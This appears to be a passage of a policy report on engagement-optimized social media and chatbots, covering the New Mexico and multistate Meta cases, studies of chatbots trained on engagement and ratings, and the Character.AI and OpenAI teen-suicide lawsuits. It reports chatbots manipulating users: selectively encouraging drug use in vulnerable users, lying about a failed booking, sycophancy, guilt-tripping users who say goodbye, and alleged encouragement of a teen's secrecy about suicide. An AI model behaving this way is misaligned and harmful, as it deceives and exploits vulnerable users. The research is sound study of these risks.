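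Those are large effects to infer from a survey. Adjusting for recorded factors doesn't remove the influence of unrecorded ones, and a teenager who is already depressed may spend more time on her phone. Another of the state's experts, Jean Twenge, relied on studies that follow teenagers over time and on experiments in which people cut back on social media. Both kinds of study are better at showing whether depression or phone use came first.

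Biedscheid preferred the state's experts because they had considered the evidence as a whole, and he thought Meta's had restricted themselves too much. Meta's experts also required stronger proof of causation than the law does. A company can be a legal cause of harm if it contributed significantly, even if poverty, violence and competing apps also contributed.

Ward's estimates may be enough to justify making Meta pay, but they are weak support for an order about ranking. They measure the effect of social media as a whole, including bullying, messages from strangers and lost sleep, so they can't show how much of the harm would disappear if Meta changed only its ranking weights.

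### What the New Mexico judge ordered

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may make the owner stop the emissions and repair the damage but may not close the factory or obstruct production. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and the harm to children as the pollution.

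Of the $567 million in the judge's order, $420 million is for treatment, and the rest is for things such as prevention and screening. New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). The state's plan would have run for 15 years, which the judge thought would mean treating harms that don't exist yet. The fund will operate for five years, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains.

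The product changes mainly concern age. The Piñon Post reports that Meta must keep improving its age checks in New Mexico, try to build a model within two years that better identifies children under 13, make underage users easier to report, and help create a portal where schools can flag those users' accounts. These measures could remove many young children from Instagram, but they won't change the order of posts in a 15-year-old's feed.

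Biedscheid did not order Meta to change autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. One reason, according to Education Week (2026), was that Meta's competitors use the same features, and he wanted to reduce the harm without making Meta's platforms uncompetitive. The Piñon Post reports that he also thought ordering Meta to change its algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

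This caution is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. Biedscheid had already held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from liability for its designs, and had heard Narayanan describe other goals for the ranking. He could have considered ordering Meta to stop using watch time in minors' feeds, which wouldn't have favoured or suppressed any particular post. In California, Davila had held that choosing to maximize engagement isn't expression, but that ruling came only a day earlier and doesn't bind a court in Santa Fe. However, Biedscheid would have had to choose a new target for Instagram with little evidence about which one would make teenagers better off.

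An outside official will check whether Meta complies, according to an advocate quoted in PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) describes the arrangement as five years of supervised reform. Before the ruling, Meta warned that it might withdraw from the state if the court imposed impractical demands. The option to leave gave it some bargaining power that a company facing a national rule would lack.

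### The states' settlement

At the federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta faced claims from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey that it had violated their consumer protection laws, and from 29 states that it had illegally collected children's data (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final decision.

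Opening statements began on 18 August 2026. On 26 August, Gonzalez Rogers approved a settlement after questioning the lawyers about it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. There was no verdict or court ruling on whether Meta had broken the law. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

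Many of Meta's commitments resemble the rules in California's SB 976, the law on personalized feeds.

| | Settlement | SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit that only a parent can lift | Two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on a personalized feed |
| Personalized feed | On, but a teenager or parent can choose a chronological one | Off unless a parent consents |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Rule blocked in court |
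| Night-time notifications | Off by default | Rule blocked in court |
| Outside information | Independent auditor for five years | Annual reports, blocked in court |

Meta will also block access to the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, silence notifications during school hours, and let teenagers switch off autoplay. EPIC called the commitments an improvement.

Courts had stopped California from requiring companies to hide like counts or silence notifications at night, but a company can agree to limits that a legislature might not be allowed to impose. The states could therefore have negotiated over what Meta's ranking system optimizes without first winning the free speech argument, but none of the terms that the attorneys general, EPIC or JURIST describe mentions this. The settlement covers features and hours, and leaves Meta free to decide what its personalized feed should optimize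 for.

The two-hour limit may still weaken the incentive to make that feed more engaging. Suppose three teenagers use Instagram for 40, 90 and 200 minutes a day, and a new set of weights would increase each one's use by 10%. Without the limit, their average use would rise by 11 minutes. With it, the heaviest user would stay at 120 minutes and the average would rise by only about four. The new weights would still increase use in an A/B test, but by less, so Meta would have less to gain from finding them.

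The limit matters most for heavy users. In Meta's data, the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, and a limit like this would cut their use by more than half. It would not help a teenager who watches for 90 minutes and wishes she had stopped after 30.

The chronological feed is optional, so few teenagers are likely to use it unless their parents insist. It is also the only one of these terms that would replace the ranking formula.

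According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and may speak to the attorneys general. This access is better than the European arrangement if the auditor uses it to measure whether the limits reduce use. Most of the changes must stay in place for at least a decade, as News From The States reports, but the audits last only half that time.

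The settlement took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Its four-month and six-month deadlines fall on 27 December 2026 and 27 February 2027, so in early December the settlement was legally binding but neither deadline had passed. There is no public evidence yet of how the changes affect teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

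### Paying afterwards or following a rule

An award can change a ranking formula only if the company expects the formula to cost more in court than it earns. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, or about $6 million every 16 minutes. If all 2,400 federal suits each produced a $6 million award and Meta paid every one, the total would be $14.4 billion, less than a month's revenue. The settlement with the states is on a similar scale, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it "peanuts".

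Even if lawsuits cost companies much more, they might not change what the companies' feeds optimize. A company can reduce its legal risk by choosing the cheapest precaution that would impress a jury, and warnings, age checks and parental controls all cost less than the revenue it would lose if people used its feed less.

One advantage of lawsuits over the design codes is that nobody has to define every harm in advance. Reasonable care is at least as vague a standard as California's "materially detrimental", but a jury applies it to one person's injury after hearing the evidence. Jurors can also consider choices that a legislator would never have known to regulate, such as a ranking weight mentioned in an internal presentation.

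Legislation can bind all competing companies, whereas a court can usually give orders only to the companies in the case. Biedscheid's reluctance to restrict features that TikTok and YouTube could keep using is therefore a reason to want legislation. When it settled, Meta (2026) similarly argued that its new protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. Meta has a commercial interest in saying so, but teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open another app.

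The settlement's payment terms are meant to address this problem. According to EPIC, about 30% of the payment, roughly $5 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making matching payments. Meta has also agreed to tighten its daily limit further if they join. The states therefore have a large financial incentive to pursue both companies, but any resulting standard will cover only hours and notifications unless someone adds ranking to the terms.

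Lawsuits have been most useful for finding out what companies optimize. Regulators in Britain and the EU can demand this information but have published little of it, while American trials have made internal documents public. A settlement can end this disclosure early. The Oakland trial was due to last six to eight weeks, with testimony expected from Mosseri and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but it ended in its second week.

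## How chatbots come to optimize for attachment

Some of the best evidence about what chatbot developers optimize comes from their own disclosures rather than from lawsuits. One company published its engagement experiments, and another explained an update that went wrong.

Attachment is a user's emotional bond with a chatbot. It becomes emotional dependence when it displaces other relationships or is hard to give up. A company can seek attachment on purpose, for example by writing a character that says it misses the user. Training a chatbot on ratings or return visits can also produce attachment unintentionally, if attached users rate it higher or return more often. A law against deliberately fostering attachment would cover a character written for that purpose, but might not cover training that has the same effect unintentionally.

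Companion apps have a clear commercial motive to encourage attachment. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five of the most popular companion apps, describes them as businesses "working to retain and monetise users" through simulated relationships. That description doesn't show how any of them trains its models.

### Rewarding longer conversations

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, tuned its chatbot to keep people talking. The method had three steps:

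1. The company went through past conversations and labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it.
2. It trained a smaller model, called a reward model, to predict that label for new replies.
3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the software showed the one the reward model scored highest.

Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. If the reward model estimates a 0.1 chance that she will reply to "Sleep well!" and a 0.6 chance that she will reply to "Wait, can I tell you a secret?", the chatbot will send the second message. Nobody at the company has to write that line or decide that the chatbot should be clingy.

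In Chai's A/B tests on live users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. Chai also ran a 30-day test in which groups of new users got different reward models. The table shows the change compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
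| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In this test, learning from users' presses of the button that requests a new reply improved retention twice as much as rewarding long conversations. A law that banned rewarding long conversations would leave a company free to learn from the button instead.

These results are more than three years old and come from a model that is very weak by current standards. Chai also measured use, not attachment, so users may have come back because the stories were better. But the company was open about its goal. Irvine and colleagues call retention the metric that commercial entities "will often aim to optimise".

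### Training on users' ratings

Ratings look like a safer target than conversation length, since users at least get to say what they like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users like replies they shouldn't. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other AI models play users who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. They repeatedly collected this feedback and trained the chatbot on it.

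In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. It still learned this when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and it kept giving the other 98% sensible advice. It used cues in what it knew about each user to tell the two groups apart. Anyone who checked the average rating, or read a few dozen random conversations, would probably have seen nothing wrong.

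The experiment's weak point is its simulated users, which the researchers built to reward bad advice. The background for the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, though Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that hint. The experiment still doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement.

Real people reward mild sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. These people were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who picked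 the challenger tended to praise its objectivity. Training on choices like these would make a chatbot more agreeable, even if the company didn't intend it.

### The GPT-4o update

This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

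OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, much as a feed's formula combines several predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In a small A/B test, the company looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. It released the update because of the users' reactions. In its initial statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*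 (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI wanted people to become attached, so it is the clearest public example of a model learning an unwanted social behavior from ratings. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor the test results.

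### Personas, memory and unprompted messages

A company can also make a chatbot warmer without retraining it, by changing the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model before the user writes anything. OpenAI and MIT did this in a four-week trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants given a ChatGPT voice prompted to be more expressive and responsive used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 minutes for those given a more professional voice.

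The best evidence that warmth itself causes attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

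People who used the warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. They at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than people found the cold ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the end as the novelty wore off. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

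Developers usually collect the preferences they train chatbots on after a single conversation, when a warm chatbot has its biggest advantage, so they will overestimate how much people keep liking it.

The evidence that memory causes attachment is weaker, though memory seems an obvious cause. Giving the model access to earlier chats made Kirk and colleagues' participants see it as slightly more of a friend but had little other effect. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask for relationship advice on five consecutive days (*Tailored to you*, 2026). Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated conversations than on whether the model remembered them. Five days, or even four weeks, may be too short to build a shared history that a user would hate to lose.

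Some companion chatbots also message users first. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes one such system, whose logs show that it generated 57,038 candidate thoughts and sent 441 of them unprompted. Users answered 92 of those messages within an hour. A company could easily tune the software that chooses which thoughts to send by learning which messages bring each user back, as TikTok did with the number and timing of its notifications. The logs don't show that this system was tuned that way.

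### Replies to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the company has a last chance to keep them in the chat. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, each time after another AI model had held a short chat with the app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

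The researchers then tested five such replies on 1,161 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 others read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
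|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained much of the response to the other messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

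The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and an extra minute and a half with it does not amount to attachment. Interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) suggest how similar messages affect people in longer relationships. Companion chatbots told users that they were needed and that the relationship was irreplaceable, and the users felt pressure to reassure the chatbot, stay or come back. Interviews can't show how common this is.

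The audit also can't show why the apps replied as they did. A company might have written the clinginess into a prompt, or the model might have learned it from engagement data or romantic fiction. On Character.ai, it might also have come from users, who write many of the characters. Of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai used them least often, even though its published method rewarded engagement directly, so the replies are a poor guide to the objective behind them.

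### Loneliness, dependence and benefit

The trial by Fang and colleagues does not establish that chatbots make people lonely, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Its preregistered questions, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about differences between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation.

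For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, contrary to the worry that engaging design increases dependence. That advantage faded among heavier users. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a night.

Taking chatbots away is a better test of cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and others for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their general well-being didn't measurably change. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they had gone back to asking friends and colleagues for help. A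 chatbot may therefore replace time with other people even when users have no emotional bond with it, and limits on romantic personas would not affect that.

The longest follow-up of companion users is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intensive use had lower well-being, which the researchers link mainly to less time with other people. The study lost 63% of its participants. It was also observational, so intensive use may not have caused the lower well-being. A person whose friendships are failing might both feel worse and turn to a chatbot.

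In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of an agreeable chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The agreeable chatbot's users spent just as much time with other people.

Other trials found no harm, or some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion for at least ten minutes a day were no lonelier after three weeks than people who played word games. Their desire to connect with others rose for the first two weeks. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites experiments in which companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being,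 and a study in which texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot.

Whether a companion chatbot helps or harms a user depends largely on what it replaces. An evening with a chatbot may be better than an evening alone but worse than an evening with a friend. The average effects are small in both directions, and the evidence that warm design creates attachment is stronger than the evidence that it leaves the typical user worse off. Averages could hide serious harm to a few people. Kirk et al. and De Freitas et al. studied only adults, while most of the laws protect minors.

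### Benchmarks for dependence

Most safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that these tests mostly miss the risks of a relationship with a chatbot. The paper defines overreliance as emotional reliance that becomes increasingly "intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing", and distinguishes the chatbot's behaviour from its effects on the user.

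The newest benchmarks measure the behaviour by having one AI model play a user talking to the chatbot and another score the transcript. In *CoMPASS* (2026), the simulated user hints at affection or dependency and goes a little further each time the chatbot accepts it. *CoMPASS* ran eight leading models through 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, and two AI judges scored the replies on seven signs drawn from attachment theory. The judges ranked the models similarly but used the scale differently, so a model's rank is more reliable than its score.

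In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with matched teenage and adult users. In evaluations that tested for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1% of the time. Emotional dependence is only one of the many harms included in that figure, which also covers areas such as learning, health and discrimination. Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

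*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, for instance by testing whether a chatbot challenges users when it should. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive. A company that chose its model for immersion could therefore get one that supports users badly.

Simulated users cannot become dependent, and a 12-turn chat is a poor substitute for a year of nightly conversations. Companies may also train chatbots specifically to do well on the tests. When Williams and colleagues added safety data to their training, the chatbot did better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity but still encouraged vulnerable users almost as much as before.

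### How chatbots differ from feeds

Chai's early system resembled a feed because its reward model picked one of four drafts in a separate step. The company could have quickly switched off that step and kept the same chatbot.

Training on a reward instead changes the chatbot that writes the replies. To undo its April update, OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, then had to restore the previous model. If a regulator ordered a company to stop using thumbs-up data, a model already trained on it would keep the behavior it had learned, so the order would also have to require retraining or a return to an older model.

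Bans on particular replies are also easier to get around. A rule against telling users "I need you" would still allow "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people chatting longer in the experiment and annoyed them less. A chatbot can learn such workarounds in training without anyone looking for them. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a chatbot learned to lie that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. After the researchers filtered such conversations out of its training, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

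Chatbots are easier for an enforcer to test than recommender feeds. Anyone can say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the replies that discourage leaving, whereas an outsider can hardly reproduce the feed of a particular 15-year-old. A rule based on a reply's effect, such as making it harder to leave, would be easier to test this way than a rule based on the company's intent, and harder to evade than a list of banned phrases.

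### What a regulator would need to see

Outside tests reveal what a chatbot does. To find out whether a company is optimizing for attachment, a regulator would need its internal records:

- the definition and weight of each reward signal, and the data behind it
- the metrics that decide which version the company launches, with the results for the versions it rejected
- the system prompts, the instructions for characters, and the rules for sending unprompted messages
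- test results for minors and for the heaviest users, as well as the averages

In April 2025, such records would have shown a regulator OpenAI's new approval signal and its lack of a launch test for sycophancy.

Like a feed's weights, reward definitions alone would not be enough, because a company could train only for helpfulness and still keep whichever version brought the most people back. The breakdown by user matters because the chatbot's treatment of a small group, such as the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, would barely affect an average.

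The tests would also have to run for weeks. Chai was already tracking new users for 30 days in 2023. A company that does this could ask those users on day 30 how hard it would be to stop using the chatbot and how much time they spend with friends. If the version with the best retention also left more people unable to stop and seeing less of their friends, the company would struggle to argue that users stayed only because the product was better.

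## Character.AI and OpenAI: lawsuits and product changes

Two families have sued chatbot companies, arguing that the companies built their products to create attachment. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, also died by suicide. Both companies later changed what teenagers can do with their chatbots, though no court had ordered them to.

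### What Garcia alleged

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) summarizes his mother's account. One character asked him to stay loyal and turn away other women's romantic interest, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without it. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. He died in February 2024.

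Garcia blamed several design features. The characters stammered, said "uhm", appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Some claimed to be therapists. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. She also alleged that the company used her son's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data to train its models. Of her allegations, this one came closest to describing the system's objective. It supported a claim for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit.

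Her other claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had worked on an earlier chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress against these defendants. Conway held that the defendants had a duty of care under Florida law because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death.

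That question will no longer be decided at trial. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). By the end of October, the settlement was final and the case was over, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

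The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's replies and that product liability law does not apply to Character.AI because it is a service.

Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage, because the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a content moderation case. Barrett suggested that an algorithm may be expressive when it carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message, and less so when it shows each user whatever that user will probably like. The California judge who called personalized feeds a mirror made a similar distinction.

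On the second argument, Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, wanted an immediate appeal of the ruling. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology is used. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. FIRE has a strong point about the chatbot's replies. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, nearly everyone would call that a restriction on speech. But a court could accept that the replies are speech and still let a family sue over missing age checks.

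What a company trains its chatbot to do is harder to classify as expression or design. When a chatbot answers a goodnight with "Wait, can I tell you a secret?", as in the earlier example, the sentence is expression, but a reward for keeping people talking is a design choice that causes harm through such sentences. Conway's reasoning favours treating the reward as a possible defect, since she held that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects.

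A company that publishes the values it wants its chatbot to express may also have a better free speech defence, because it can argue that the replies carry out human editorial decisions. A company that simply trains its chatbot on return visits would find that harder to argue. Conway's order doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court appears to have reviewed it before the settlement.

### What the Raines alleged

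Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by Edelson PC, alleges that his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March 2025. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see. His parents allege that ChatGPT later urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. He died on 11 April 2025.

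The Raines blame features of ChatGPT that stored personal details, expressed human-like empathy, flattered users, and encouraged them to send another message. They also blame changes to OpenAI's written rules for the model. Before May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. It then replaced this with an instruction to let people feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content but still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm.

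The family argues that OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement. OpenAI may instead have made them because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The rules describe how OpenAI wanted the model to reply, but not which reward signals it trained on or which measure it used to choose between versions. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI did disclose a new reward signal, came out about two weeks after Adam's death.

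The evidence about long conversations may help the family more. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests and 73.5% in longer dialogues. The dialogues may also have been harder in other ways. But if safeguards weaken as conversations continue, any feature that prolongs them also makes them more dangerous, and a jury could call that a defect without deciding what OpenAI was trying to maximize.

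The Raines are suing OpenAI for product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, and want an injunction as well as damages. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*), including *Raine* (Superior Court of California, 2026, *Order Re*). No verdict or ruling on the speech question appears to have followed.

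### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the more drastic change. On 29 October 2025, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, though they could still make videos and stories with the characters. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that shrank as the date approached, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also introduced age assurance, which Garcia called "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved" in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

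OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. On the day the Raines sued, it published plans to improve how it blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Parental controls, another end-user tool, followed within weeks. The Raines' lawyers object that the controls are optional. OpenAI later added age prediction, which works more like a default. It estimates from how people use ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and gives likely minors stricter settings.

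In October 2025, OpenAI also said it had trained its model to respond better to users who showed signs of emotional reliance, and that it would test future models for this before release.

| Change | What it altered | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI closes open-ended chat to under-18s | Access | No independent result known |
| OpenAI's parental controls | A feature | A *Washington Post* reporter bypassed them in minutes, according to the Raines' lawyers |
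| OpenAI's age prediction | Which settings a user gets | No independent result known |
| OpenAI's work on emotional reliance | The model's training and launch tests | Mainly OpenAI |

Only the last change affected training. Even there, a launch test sets a minimum standard, and OpenAI could still choose whichever passing version brings the most people back. In a post on 14 October 2025, which the Raines' complaint reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would soon be able to act like a friend for people who wanted one, and "not because we are usage-maxxing". Outsiders can't verify that claim without seeing how OpenAI selects its models.

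A simple way to check Character.AI's changes would be to repeat the 2025 test of how companion apps reply to a goodbye. If its characters still discouraged adults from leaving as often as they did then, the company would have changed who could use the product but not how it behaved.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms that Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but did not say how much each had cost, so it is unclear whether the lawsuits or the ban on teenage chat contributed much to its failure.

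Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up in November, won the bidding for the app. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required disclosure. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. By comparison, Google's 2024 deal for a licence to the company's models was worth $2.7 billion, according to Garcia's complaint. Disney, which had once demanded that Character.AI remove its characters, bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. In early December, both sales still needed approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, who had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

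A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. By their count, the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. That protection depends on its age checks, so a 15-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult could still have her chats transferred.

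The states also asked Shannon to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has obtained similar orders before. In 2022, it made the weight-loss company WW International destroy any models built with data the company had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme. Destroying a model removes whatever it learned from those children, which deleting their chats might not do. But the buyer could use adults' data to train a replacement for the same objective.

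### State lawsuits and the federal inquiry

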